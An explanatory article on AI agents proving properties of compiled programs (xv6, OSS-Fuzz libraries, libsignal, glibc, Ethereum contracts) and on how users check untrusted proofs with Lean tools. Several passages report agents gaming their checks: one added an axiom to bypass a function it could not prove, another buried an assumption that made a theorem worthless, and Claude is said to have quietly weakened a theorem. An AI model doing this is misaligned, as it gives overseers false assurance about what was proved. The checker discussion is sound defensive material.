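The work uncovered 13 bugs, ten of them in the kernel and one in its `grep` program. Several could crash the kernel. Some of the others would have been hard to find by ordinary testing. For instance, RISC-V processors may keep old instructions in a cache after new ones have replaced them in memory, and xv6 didn't clear this cache before it ran a newly loaded program. The developers tested xv6 on the QEMU emulator, which didn't show this behaviour, but a real RISC-V board did.

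Another bug was in the official Sail model. The page table maps a program's addresses to physical memory, and a processor marks the entries it uses. To mark an entry, the model wrote the whole entry back without checking that it was still valid. If one core cleared an entry to free memory, another core could then restore it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the bug because they couldn't complete the proof about page tables, and the model's developers agreed that it was a mistake.

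The last bug was in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. In Sail, "A and B" doesn't run B if A is false, but the Lean translation ran B anyway, along with its side effects. The bug was discovered when an agent ported the finished proof from Rocq to Lean. The Rocq and Lean translations of the same Sail text described two different processors, so the translators belong in the trusted base too.

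The page-table mistake was fairly safe because it let the modelled processor do something that real ones shouldn't, which blocked a proof. Leaving out something that real hardware does is more dangerous, since the proof then succeeds and nobody is alerted. To look for such gaps, Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short test programs and ran them on QEMU, a StarFive board and a simulation of the CVA6 processor (the disk and serial-port tests ran only on QEMU). For each observed result, they tried to prove that the model could produce it too.

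The tests turned up 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model's disk carried out requests strictly in order, while QEMU's could reorder them. The original memory model also wrongly gave all cores the same view of memory at every moment. Both gaps required changes to the model and the proofs, and 77 tests can't rule out further gaps.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only safety, meaning that the system never does anything wrong. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it, though running xv6 in an emulator is enough to see that it does print. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process learning another's secrets.

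The revised memory model is still stricter than the RISC-V standard, which lets processors reorder memory accesses more freely, so the theorem doesn't cover a chip that makes full use of that freedom. The Sail model also fixes the size and layout of the cache for address translations, which can vary in real processors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote the models of the disk, the serial ports and the interrupt controller themselves, so these lack the Sail model's independent backing.

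A short Python script copies the kernel's bytes from the ELF file into Rocq, and users have to trust that script. The theorem also assumes that those bytes are in memory at power-on. As with CakeML's Silver processor, no proof about the bytes can establish that.

To understand the console theorem, readers need to read only its statement and the definitions behind it, which come to 4,627 lines plus about 21,000 for the Sail model. That is still a lot, but an earlier error shows why reading it matters. Late in the project, the theorem about surviving crashes assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither author had read in full. They found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

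Another agent couldn't prove a function correct because the function had a real bug, so it added a new axiom to get around the problem. An automatic report of the axioms the main theorem depends on exposed the addition.

### What a recompilation costs

A theorem that contains a program's bytes applies to only one build. Adding a line of C to xv6 can move most of the functions after it, which changes the addresses inside instructions throughout the kernel. Proofs that mention those addresses then stop working. This used to be a strong argument against proving machine code directly, since hardly anyone would repair thousands of lines of proof after every compilation.

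Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6 and could measure the work for 25 of those updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a human. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the C code had gained a check, so the specification had to change along with the addresses. The 25 updates together used 1.8% of the project's agent time. Checking the whole development takes another 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

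These costs are low enough for a developer who releases a new version every few weeks. Repairing the proof is less convenient for somebody who compiles xv6 at home with a different version of GCC, which may generate different instructions throughout the kernel. No theorem covers the new binary until an agent repairs the proof. Handwritten assembly like Amazon's mostly avoids the problem, because no optimiser selects the instructions and the bytes change mainly when somebody edits the routine.

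The Sail model also changes. Correcting the page-table mistake brought in other updates to the model, and adapting the proofs took 10.9 hours of agent time, even though the kernel did not have to change.

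## What have AI agents proved about compiled programs?

The xv6 kernel that AI agents proved correct is a small teaching system. Four other projects from 2026 applied similar methods to widely used C libraries, the Signal messenger's encryption code, a Linux program for ordinary PC processors, and Ethereum contracts. In all four, agents wrote a proof about the finished machine code or bytecode, and Rocq or Lean checked it. The projects differ a lot in how close the proved file is to the one people run.

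### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library has one or more entry points, short functions that pass a string of bytes to the library. For an imaginary parser, an entry point might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
  parser *p = parser_new();
  parser_read(p, data, size);
  parser_free(p);
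  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls the function with millions of different inputs and waits for a crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property. For one compiled program B, it is roughly:

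In the modelled environment, B exits normally on every byte string under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

There are about 2 to the power of 512 million such strings. In Gopinathan's test of lean-zip, 19 hours of fuzzing tried fewer than 2²⁷.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the specifications came from automatically converting the existing fuzz tests. This saves a great deal of work because nobody has to write down what each library should do, but it also makes the theorems narrow. They don't cover functions that no entry point calls, and a decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy them unless the test checked the output. Unlike lean-zip's round-trip theorem, they cover damaged and hostile files, but they guarantee only that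 the program doesn't crash on them.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 proof needed about 180 lines per instruction. That difference is unsurprising, because xv6 has to handle eight cores, interrupts and devices, while each fuzz-test program has a single thread.

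The work also uncovered bugs, because a proof cannot succeed while any input can still crash the program. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. For a library with such a bug, the theorem applies only to the repaired code and gives no guarantee to users of older versions.

Claude also proved a stronger property of one program, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

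Anyone who relies on the no-crash theorems has to trust Rocq, the conversion of fuzz tests into specifications, and the models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux. Those models don't cover threads, dynamic linking or abnormal hardware behaviour.

### The proved build and the shipped build

Claude's theorems are about RISC-V programs that each contain a copy of musl, a small C library. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most users have x86 or ARM processors. Their programs also load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, as a separate shared file, so hardly anyone has a file that contains the proved bytes.

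The two builds share most of their source code, so a theorem about one is some evidence about the other, but C's undefined behaviour makes the inference unreliable. Suppose a library divides by a number from its input without checking for zero. Under the RISC-V standard, dividing an integer by zero gives a number with every bit set, and the program carries on. An x86 processor raises an exception, and Linux normally kills the process. A theorem that the RISC-V program never crashes could therefore be true even though the x86 program crashes, unless the specification counts the division itself as an error.

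A proof about the C source avoids this problem because it has to show that the division by zero never happens. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) took this approach with part of the library behind the `.xz` compression format. Their agents proved 22 theorems about decoder functions in Clight, CompCert's C dialect. The work exposed undefined behaviour in a case where the raw LZMA1 decoder gets no input. People controlled the models and specifications, and agents built the proofs, using 1,595 sessions for `lzma_decode` alone.

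If callers meet the theorems' preconditions, CompCert can extend such results to the assembly it generates for any processor it supports. But Linux distributions generally compile liblzma with GCC or clang, so applying the results to those builds requires trusting the compiler.

For now, most people can benefit from the OSS-Fuzz proofs mainly through the bug fixes, which go into the shared source code and so can reach every build.

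### Signal's encryption down to ARM instructions

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents from Google DeepMind that proved properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. These properties are much stronger than the absence of crashes, since a program can run without crashing and still leak everything its user writes.

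The protocol starts with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two devices agree on a secret key. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. This should provide forward secrecy, meaning someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. It should also provide post-compromise security, meaning the conversation becomes secret again after the thief loses access to the device.

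EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) outlines the two kinds of proof DeepMind used. One is the computational proof, in which the attacker can be any efficient program and the theorem bounds its chance of success. These proofs cover message confidentiality, message authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. They assume that the underlying cryptographic primitives are as strong as believed and that the attacker has no quantum computer.

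A symbolic proof is more idealised because it assumes that nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. DeepMind used such a proof to show that the handshake stays secret even from a future attacker with a quantum computer, the most powerful attacker considered. The other proofs model cryptography more realistically but don't cover this attacker.

These results all concern one binary, a small command-line program for 64-bit ARM that combines libsignal's unmodified code with a test harness. The program sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a figure of over three million.

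About 26,000 lines of specifications and ARM semantics have to be right, which is close to the number for xv6's console theorem. The Sail model of Arm alone has 113,000 lines, so DeepMind's semantics must either cover only part of the architecture or describe it much more concisely. One agent writes specifications under human guidance, and other agents write the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. This should stop the proof-writing agents from quietly weakening a theorem the way Claude did with Axon.

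A specification of secrecy can easily be so weak that even broken code satisfies it. To test for this, the DeepMind team put two historical bugs back into test binaries and proved in Lean that each binary violated a symbolic security theorem. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, which could just mean that the agents weren't good enough. But the test covered only two bugs and only the symbolic specification, not the computational one.

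VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels such as timing, and key generation as outside the proof. Key generation is a serious omission for somebody who distrusts the program's author. If a program chose its keys from a short list that an attacker also had, the attacker could read every message even if the rest of the encryption worked perfectly.

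Leaving out the apps is a different kind of omission. Most phones have ARM processors, so much of the same instruction-set model would apply. But an app's code comes from a different build, and the app could send a copy of a message elsewhere before libsignal encrypts it.

### Proving the Rust source instead

Most of libsignal is written in Rust, and another way to verify such code is to prove properties of its source code. Microsoft does this for SymCrypt, as Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*.

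Their example is a simplified function from ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. It receives a reference to a number x and replaces x with

x − ⌊(x × R) / 2³²⌋ × Q, where Q = 3,329 and R = 1,290,168.

R is 2³²/Q rounded up. If x is less than Q, then x × R is less than 2³², so the rounded fraction is 0 and x stays the same. If x is between Q and 2Q − 1, the rounded fraction is 1, and the function subtracts Q once. Either way, the result is the remainder of x divided by Q, computed without a slow division.

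Rust's rules prevent other parts of the program from using x while this function holds a reference that allows it to change x. The Aeneas translator relies on these rules to turn the function into a Lean function that takes the old x and returns the new one, with no pointers or memory. The theorem is then:

If x < 2Q, the function returns x mod Q and does not panic.

A panic is Rust's controlled response to an error such as overflow. The proof takes two lines because Lean's automation handles the arithmetic. Proofs about machine code must deal with memory explicitly, which is a large part of the work Aeneas avoids.

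Ho and colleagues have written 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. Users must trust Aeneas, the Rust compiler, and Charon, which extracts the compiler's intermediate code for Aeneas. They must also trust the axioms the team wrote to describe some standard-library functions and special processor instructions. Aeneas doesn't support raw pointers or concurrency, so people have to write models by hand for any function that uses them.

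The DeepMind theorem does not depend on the Rust compiler, but it covers a test program that nobody uses to send messages. Microsoft's proofs cover Rust code that the company deploys, including its implementations of ML-KEM and the SHA-3 hash function. They apply on both x86-64 and ARM, and recompiling the same source with new settings doesn't by itself invalidate them. Someone who uses libsignal in a phone app still has to trust a Rust compiler, so DeepMind's approach fully helps them only if somebody proves the app's own build correct.

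Neither project proves anything about timing. Microsoft looks for leaks in SymCrypt's binaries by other means, including fuzzing.

The time needed for source-level proofs has fallen quickly. Ho and colleagues initially needed about six months to verify one component of ML-KEM. An agent can now specify, implement and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review.

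### A complete run on an x86 processor

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began their project in mid-September 2026, starting with the x86 processor and the C library glibc, both of which the RISC-V proofs had avoided. On 30 October, Leip announced what he believes is the first published proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program that includes glibc.

A C program executes many instructions before it reaches `main`, the function where the programmer's own code begins. With glibc on x86, a plain program typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as one with musl on RISC-V. Some of those instructions vary with the processor, because glibc contains several versions of functions such as `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, and picks one at start-up. The version for Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl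 version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 branches.

Two users can therefore run files with the same digest but execute different instructions. To account for this, the theorem assumes that the program runs on the exact processor model in Zellic's development machine.

Linux adds a small library, called the vDSO, to each process. This library isn't in the binary, so comparing the binary's digest would not reveal a change to it. The theorem therefore assumes that the process has either the exact vDSO from Zellic's test system or none.

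It also assumes that the kernel never refuses a request for memory, that nothing outside the process interferes with it, and that the user hasn't changed glibc's optional settings. Under these and a few other conditions, it covers every run from the system call that starts the program to the one that ends it:

Every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck in glibc's start-up code before reaching `main`, but the theorem still limits what it may do, including what it may output.

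The second sentence is an escape clause like CakeML's, since a program that always crashed before `main` would satisfy the theorem.

Zellic's model covers single-threaded programs that contain all their library code and load at a fixed address. Typical Linux programs load shared libraries, and many now load at a random address to make attacks harder, so this binary differs from most programs people run. The release is a research preview. It shows that agents and experts can handle glibc and x86, which had been in serious doubt, but one program isn't enough to show how much work it would take to verify a hundred more.

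### Contracts whose bytecode anyone can read

Smart contracts on Ethereum suit this method much better. They are small, with at most 24 KB of deployed code each, and they often control enough money to justify a separate proof. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's Lean framework, EquiVM, has proofs for 35 real contracts. Most are written in Solidity, with compiler versions from 0.5.16 to 0.8.37. The set includes the core contracts of large lending and exchange systems such as Compound III and Uniswap v4.

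For each contract, an agent first writes a specification in Stele, a language that resembles Solidity but treats numbers as unlimited. The difference matters when a token transfer adds `value` to the recipient's balance. A balance has 256 bits, so a sum of 2²⁵⁶ doesn't fit. The same line of Solidity silently turns that sum into 0 when compiled with a version before 0.8, but from 0.8 on it makes the contract revert, which cancels the call and undoes its changes. The Stele specification has to state explicitly what happens, and the proof shows that the bytecode does it.

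The refinement theorem covers every call from every starting state. If the bytecode succeeds, the specification must have a successful run with the same final accounts and return data. If the bytecode reverts, the specification must have a run that reverts. Some faults, such as a jump to an illegal address, have no counterpart in Stele, so the proof also shows that they never happen. The theorem doesn't compare the events that a contract records, so it doesn't guarantee that software can rely on those events to track payments.

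The specification starts as an automatic translation of the contract's source, so it can repeat the source's mistakes. A contract that lets anybody withdraw all the money could still have a valid refinement proof. But an auditor can look for that mistake in the Stele text without reading the bytecode.

The nine contracts with detailed measurements total 8,229 lines of compiled source. Each specification took 1 to 5 hours to write, and each proof took 6 to 35 hours. Agents completed four of the nine proofs from the initial prompt alone, and the others needed a few human inputs. After the source of one contract changed, repairing its proof took less than 2 hours, compared with 18 hours for the original proof. Repairing a proof after a change of compiler settings can also take a fraction of the original time.

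The trusted base includes the model of Ethereum's virtual machine, which passes all the official conformance tests for the Cancun version of Ethereum. It also includes Lean's compiler, because checking computations on large byte strings in Lean's kernel used too much memory. Some proofs instead use `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. Some of the SymCrypt proofs use it too. This dependency is awkward for a proof meant to avoid trusting compilers, although it is on Lean's compiler, not Solidity's.

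Matching the proof to the running program is unusually easy on Ethereum. Every full node stores the bytecode at each contract's address and executes those bytes when somebody calls the contract, so a user can ask a node for the bytecode and compare it with the bytes in the theorem. Nobody can later replace the code at that address, so one comparison is enough. Users of lean-zip or Signal have no similar public record of what their own computer or phone has loaded.

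Some complications remain. Many contracts are proxies, which forward calls to code at another address. If an administrator can change that address, the user has to check which code the proxy currently uses. Some contracts also write values, such as an owner's address, into their bytecode during deployment, so the comparison has to allow for differences in those positions. Ethereum's upgrades can also change the machine that executes the bytecode, even though the bytes stay the same. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou point out that one proof can last for a contract's lifetime, but this depends on the old instructions keeping their meaning.

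### How this competes with verified compilers

| Programs | What the theorem guarantees | Size or time | Trusted besides the proof checker | Difference from what people run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, on RISC-V | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million lines | RISC-V and Linux models; conversion of fuzz tests | Processor, C library and linking |
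| One test program with libsignal, on ARM | Secrecy and authenticity of one-to-one messages | About 6.5 million lines; four weeks | About 26,000 lines of specifications and ARM semantics | The apps are different programs; key generation has no proof |
| One program with glibc, on x86 | A specified ending for every run that reaches `main` | About six weeks from the project's start to publication | x86 and Linux models | One processor model, one thread, no shared libraries |
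| 35 Ethereum contracts | Bytecode refines its specification | Six to 35 hours of proof time for each of nine contracts | Ethereum model; Lean's compiler | None in the code, if the deployed bytes match |

For Ethereum contracts, proving each binary is already competitive with building a compiler such as Paradigm's Solidus, which took over 1,700 hours of agent time. The nine contracts in EquiVM's measurements took six to 35 hours each, so the same time would cover roughly 50 to 280 similar contracts. The comparison is rough because the projects used different models and counted time differently. But EquiVM works with the bytecode that standard compilers already produce, while Solidus is unfinished and produces much longer bytecode.

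The libraries are a harder case. If a Linux distribution shipped all 123 for four processor families, with one proof for each build, it would need 492 proofs, and a compiler update could break all of them. If each repair took 35 minutes, the median for xv6, repairing them all would take about 290 hours of agent time. A large company could manage that, but it is a lot for volunteers. The estimate also excludes the work of writing the original proofs and a good model of each processor.

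A verified compiler needs no new proof when somebody recompiles the same source. However, its theorem only transfers properties that somebody has already proved about that source, and most C libraries have no such proofs. Agents working directly on a binary can prove one useful property, such as the absence of crashes, without first proving the source free of undefined behaviour. The library's developers can also keep using GCC or clang, which produce faster code than a verified compiler.

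## How can a user check an untrusted author's proof against the file in hand?

AI agents wrote most of the recent proofs about machine code, and a user may have no reason to trust the agents or the company that runs them. If the program and its proof arrive together, the user can check the proof against the program. Necula worked out how to do this for small programs in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

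### A program that arrives with its proof

Necula wanted an operating system to be able to run a stranger's machine code inside its own kernel, where one bad memory access can crash the whole computer. One option was to accept only code with a trusted signature. He objected that trusted people, and the compilers they write, also make mistakes and may even act maliciously. His alternative has four steps:

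1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It defines which operations are allowed, what the recipient guarantees when calling the code, and what the code must guarantee when it returns.
2. The author derives a formula, the verification condition, from the machine code and the policy. The author then proves the formula and ships the proof with the code.
3. The recipient derives the formula again from the code received, and checks that the supplied proof proves it.
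4. If it does, the recipient can run the code any number of times without further checks.

The recipient never relies on the author's copy of the formula, so an author cannot cheat by supplying a valid proof about a different program.

A packet filter is a program that decides which network packets to let through. In a toy example, the kernel puts a packet's address in register r1 and guarantees that the 64 bytes starting there are readable. The kernel lets the packet through unless the filter returns 0 in r0.

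```
LD   r0, 12(r1)    // r0 = the byte at address r1 + 12
RET
```

The recipient works backwards from the end. This policy places no condition on the returned number, so nothing has to hold before `RET`. The load adds the condition that its address is readable. The whole formula is:

For every r1, if r1 + k is readable whenever 0 ≤ k < 64, then r1 + 12 is readable.

The proof is to take k = 12. Longer programs need a few more rules. A branch, for example, produces one condition for each path. For a loop, the author supplies an invariant, and the formula requires it to hold when the program reaches the loop and after each iteration. A false invariant makes the formula unprovable, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the author's choice.

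Suppose somebody alters the filter on its way to the recipient. If they change 12 to 80, the formula requires r1 + 80 to be readable, which nobody can prove under this policy. If they change 12 to 20, the old proof fails, but they can replace it with one that takes k = 20. The recipient will accept the new proof, and the filter will still read only the packet. If they insert `ADD r0, 256, r0` before the return, the formula doesn't change, so the old proof still passes. In all three cases, tampering leads either to rejection or to code that is still safe, as Necula claims.

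Necula tried the method on real packet filters and reports that they ran faster than similar filters made with other techniques. In a second case study, he wrote a function in DEC Alpha assembly that adds up a list of integers for a Standard ML program. The policy was the ML compiler's rules for laying out data in memory. He proved that code with a valid proof reads only memory that the rules allow and returns a result of the right type if it finishes, though the policy doesn't require it to finish.

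### Safe code may still be the wrong code

In Necula's scheme, the recipient has to trust the proof checker, the program that derives the formula to be proved, and the rules in the policy. If even one rule about how ML lays out a list is wrong, unsafe code could pass the check with a valid proof.

Andrew Appel's "foundational" proof-carrying code, from 2001, removes much of the need for this trust. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, explains that Necula's system can take typing rules as axioms, while Appel's requires somebody to define them from more basic axioms. The recipient then trusts a general-purpose logic, its checker and a definition of the processor's instructions. Authors can invent their own typing rules without adding to what the recipient must trust. The proofs about xv6 and libsignal also rest on an instruction-set model and a general proof checker.

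Vanegue's main point applies to both forms. He calls it a widespread misconception that proof-carrying code can show that a program is the intended one, because several programs can satisfy the same proof, a problem he calls proof aliasing. The toy filter with the extra `ADD` is an example. A byte is at most 255, so r0 is now between 256 and 511, and the filter lets every packet through. The code is still safe for the kernel to run, but it would no longer protect a network.

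He considers an ideal system in which each proof fits exactly one program, but then even two programs with identical behaviour would need different proofs. In practice, he advises combining the proof with an integrity check, such as a signature. A stronger policy also helps. If the toy policy required r0 to be 0 exactly when byte 12 is 0, the altered filter would fail. Modern theorems that contain the program's bytes avoid part of the problem, because the old theorem doesn't apply to an altered file. But the author can still supply a different file with its own valid theorem, and if the specification is weak, that file may do something the user doesn't want.

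### Verifiers for sandboxed code

If the policy is simple enough, the author doesn't have to send a proof. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) runs untrusted 64-bit ARM code inside another program, such as a browser. The code gets a 4 GiB region of memory, and before it runs, a verifier checks that it can't reach memory outside that region.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, describe how this works. Register x21 contains the start of the region, and the code may never change it. With some exceptions, loads and stores must take their address from x18, and code may set x18 only with instructions of this form:

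```
add x18, x21, w5, uxtw
```

Here w5 is the lower 32 bits of x5. The region starts at a multiple of 4 GiB, so the lower 32 bits of x21 are 0, and the result combines the upper 32 bits of x21 with w5. If x21 is 0x700000000 and x5 is 0x912345678, then x18 becomes 0x712345678, which is inside the region. An address that was already inside the region stays the same.

The verifier is a list of permitted instructions, which the code may use in any order, so its correctness can be checked one instruction at a time. Sotoudeh and Yedidia wrote an invariant of about 20 lines, which requires, for example, that x21 is unchanged and that x18 points into the region or just beside it. An SMT solver then confirmed that each permitted instruction, if the invariant holds before it runs, accesses nothing outside the region and either preserves the invariant or stops the program. By induction, no sequence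 of permitted instructions can access anything outside the region.

The check went through all 2³² possible encodings to find the permitted instructions. The whole check took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two variants. It found no bugs in the verifier, only gaps in LFI's written specification. Earlier versions of the verifier had bugs because some permitted instructions changed registers in ways the developers hadn't expected.

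The developers do this work once, and a user only has to run the verifier on each new program. The user still trusts the ARM model, the solver, the code that connects them, and LFI's runtime, which sets up the memory. Program authors have to use a modified compiler because ordinary compiled code rarely passes the verifier. The guarantee is also narrow. A user can contain an unknown image decoder, but the decoder may do anything inside its 4 GiB, including produce the wrong picture.

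Linux does something similar with eBPF, small programs that users load into the kernel. Its verifier tracks the range of values each register can hold, so it sometimes rejects safe code. Suppose r1 is between 0 and 15, and a program sets r2 = 15 − r1 and then reads position r1 + r2 of a 16-byte buffer. The position is always 15, but the ranges alone allow anything from 0 to 30. In *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), Hao Sun and Zhendong Su let the program's side supply the missing proof. The kernel generates the condition that must hold, a solver outside the kernel finds a proof, and the kernel checks it. As in Necula's scheme, the recipient chooses the formula and doesn't have to trust whoever proved it.

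### Accepting a large proof from an untrusted author

With the 2026 proofs, the author usually supplies the theorem as well as the proof. To regain the protection of Necula's scheme, users have to choose the theorem themselves. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. That is a sensible default even for an agent with no bad intentions, since agents have weakened theorems and added axioms when they got stuck.

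The theorem contains a list of bytes, which the user should generate again from the file on disk. For an ordinary executable, this includes working out the address where each part is loaded. The script is short, but the user should write it or read it closely, because if it produces the wrong list, the theorem is about some other program.

In Lean, the user can put the result into a "challenge" file with the statement to be proved. For a no-crash theorem like those about the OSS-Fuzz libraries, it might look like this:

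```lean
import ProcessorModel   -- from a source the user trusts
import FileBytes        -- made by the user from the file

theorem no_crash (input : ByteArray)
    (h : input.size < 67108864) :
    ExitsNormally fileBytes input := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands for a missing proof. The author must supply a proof of the same theorem, with the same definitions. If the author's proof is about a file that differs by one byte, the two definitions of `fileBytes` differ and an automatic comparison fails.

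**The user has to read the statement and its definitions.** In the example, what the proof establishes depends on the definition of `ExitsNormally`, and the checker can't determine whether that definition is the right one. Authors can also define their own notation, so a line that looks familiar may mean something else. Some independent checkers can print the statement without the author's notation.

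In the libsignal proof by Chaudhuri and colleagues, someone should read about one line in every 250, and the rest can be skipped. Leip argues that much of this reading only has to be done once, since many proofs can share one model of the processor and operating system. But Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that these models are still large and need checking too. Projects like CompCert and seL4 had years of peer review and their authors' reputations behind them. AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified" software, by his guess perhaps a thousandfold, and that kind of scrutiny can't keep up.

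The company Axiom has described doing this reading when it had an agent prove that its circuits for two standard hash functions were correct. People first compared the Lean specifications with the published US standards, down to the constants and rotation amounts. This comparison is easier than judging most specifications because the standards already exist.

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The three standard axioms are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing. Any other axiom is an assumption that somebody added, and the theorem may be false if that assumption is false. Rute (2025) recommended on Lean's forum that a checking tool work out the axioms independently, because `#print axioms` is user-interface code that may have bugs.

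The user should build the project and rerun the checker in a sandbox, on a machine that has never built the author's files. Building a Lean project runs code that its author wrote, and a hostile project could take over the machine, after which none of the machine's results could be trusted.

### What the Lean tools add

A successful build is weak evidence when the author is untrusted. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) notes that Lean will compile a file with a missing proof, an unsound axiom or a subtly restated theorem, and that all three are common in AI-generated proofs. A determined author could also use Lean's programming features to record a theorem that the kernel never checked. Three tools guard against progressively more of these problems. The pages for two of them on Reservoir, Lean's package index, list the checks they make (*SafeVerify*; *Comparator*).

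| Tool | What it adds to an ordinary build | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Runs the stored declarations through the kernel again | Does not compare the theorem with the user's statement; trusts the format of the stored files |
| SafeVerify | Also compares the author's file with a trusted one, and allows only the three standard axioms | Does not recheck imported files by default; the user has to arrange the sandbox |
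| Comparator | Builds in a sandbox, exports the proof as text, compares the statements and checks the proof with one or two kernels | Trusts the sandbox, the files that the user's statement imports, and at least one kernel |

Lean has included lean4checker since version 4.28, under the name leanchecker. Comparator is the strictest of the three, and Keles writes that it is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. It avoids loading the author's compiled files directly, because Lean maps such files into memory and a malformed one could be used for an attack. It can also run nanoda as a second kernel, so that a false proof has to pass both checks. Lean runs a public test suite for independent checkers, the Kernel Arena, which includes proofs that a checker should reject.

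Setting up Comparator takes some care. One project listed on Reservoir pins the sandbox, the exporter and Comparator to exact versions, and warns that the sandbox's tagged releases lack fixes that Comparator needs.

An author can try to evade a check by changing what the statement means, adding an assumption, bypassing the kernel, exploiting a bug in it, or attacking the machine it runs on. Comparator addresses all of these to some extent, but only if the user's own statement is right. It also can't check whether a definition is suitable when the user leaves it for the author to fill in. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by proving it equivalent to a statement the author chooses. The intended choices are "true" and "false", but an author could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Similarly, an author who gets to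 define `ExitsNormally` could make the no-crash theorem trivial.

### Native evaluation

Proofs can use `native_decide` for computations too demanding for Lean's kernel, as some of EquiVM's do, but they are then only as reliable as Lean's compiler.

Proofs by native evaluation also depend on replacement code. Lean lets a library attach a faster implementation to a function. The compiled program runs that implementation, while the kernel uses the original definition. If the two give different answers, native evaluation can "prove" something false, so anyone who accepts such a proof must trust every replacement the computation uses. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside a few vetted tools, but not in arbitrary code. External checkers can't confirm these steps because they don't have Lean's compiler.

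Since Lean 4.29, `native_decide` has added a separate axiom for each computation, so the user can at least see how many computations there are. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, doesn't allow `native_decide`, according to a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). SafeVerify rejects proofs that use it, and so does Comparator unless the user adds the axioms to the permitted list. The EquiVM proofs that use it would therefore need changes to pass.

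Most published AI proofs in mathematics seem not to use `native_decide`. *ProofGate* audited 635 proofs from the DeepSeek and Kimina provers and found that all but 11 passed with only the strict trusted base. Those 11 were exactly the ones that used `native_decide`. The audited proofs were for competition problems, though. Proofs about binaries have to compute with long strings of bytes, so using `native_decide` is more tempting there.

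### What rechecking costs

The strict tools take seconds or minutes to check a small proof. Xin and colleagues ran 1,000 requests from their online proof service through three checkers on a 16-processor machine. The median time was 0.97 seconds for their own tool, 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 seconds for Comparator. Comparator failed to finish 62 of the requests within ten minutes. Much of the extra time is spent reloading and rechecking imported files.

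Their tool and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that both completed. This agreement offers limited reassurance to a user who faces a hostile author, because the requests came from ordinary use and both tools rejected 880 of them and accepted only 58. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could craft a false proof that passes their tool but fails the stricter ones.

The xv6 proof is the best guide to how long proofs with millions of lines take to check. Its 1.6 million lines of Rocq took 81 minutes on 24 cores, or about 20 core-hours per million lines. If other proofs take about as long per line, their checking times are roughly as follows.

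| Proof | Lines | Core-hours | Time on an 8-core computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fuzz-test binary with 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 12 | 1.5 hours |
| xv6 | 1.6 million | 32 | 4 hours |
| Test program with libsignal | 6.5 million | 130 | 16 hours |
| All 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries | 180 million | 3,600 | 19 days |

These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. The libsignal proof is in Lean, not Rocq, and a large proof may run out of memory on a home computer. The line counts are also uncertain. The table uses OpenNET's figure of 180 million lines for the libraries, but Keles gives a billion for the same project, which would take more than five times as long to check.

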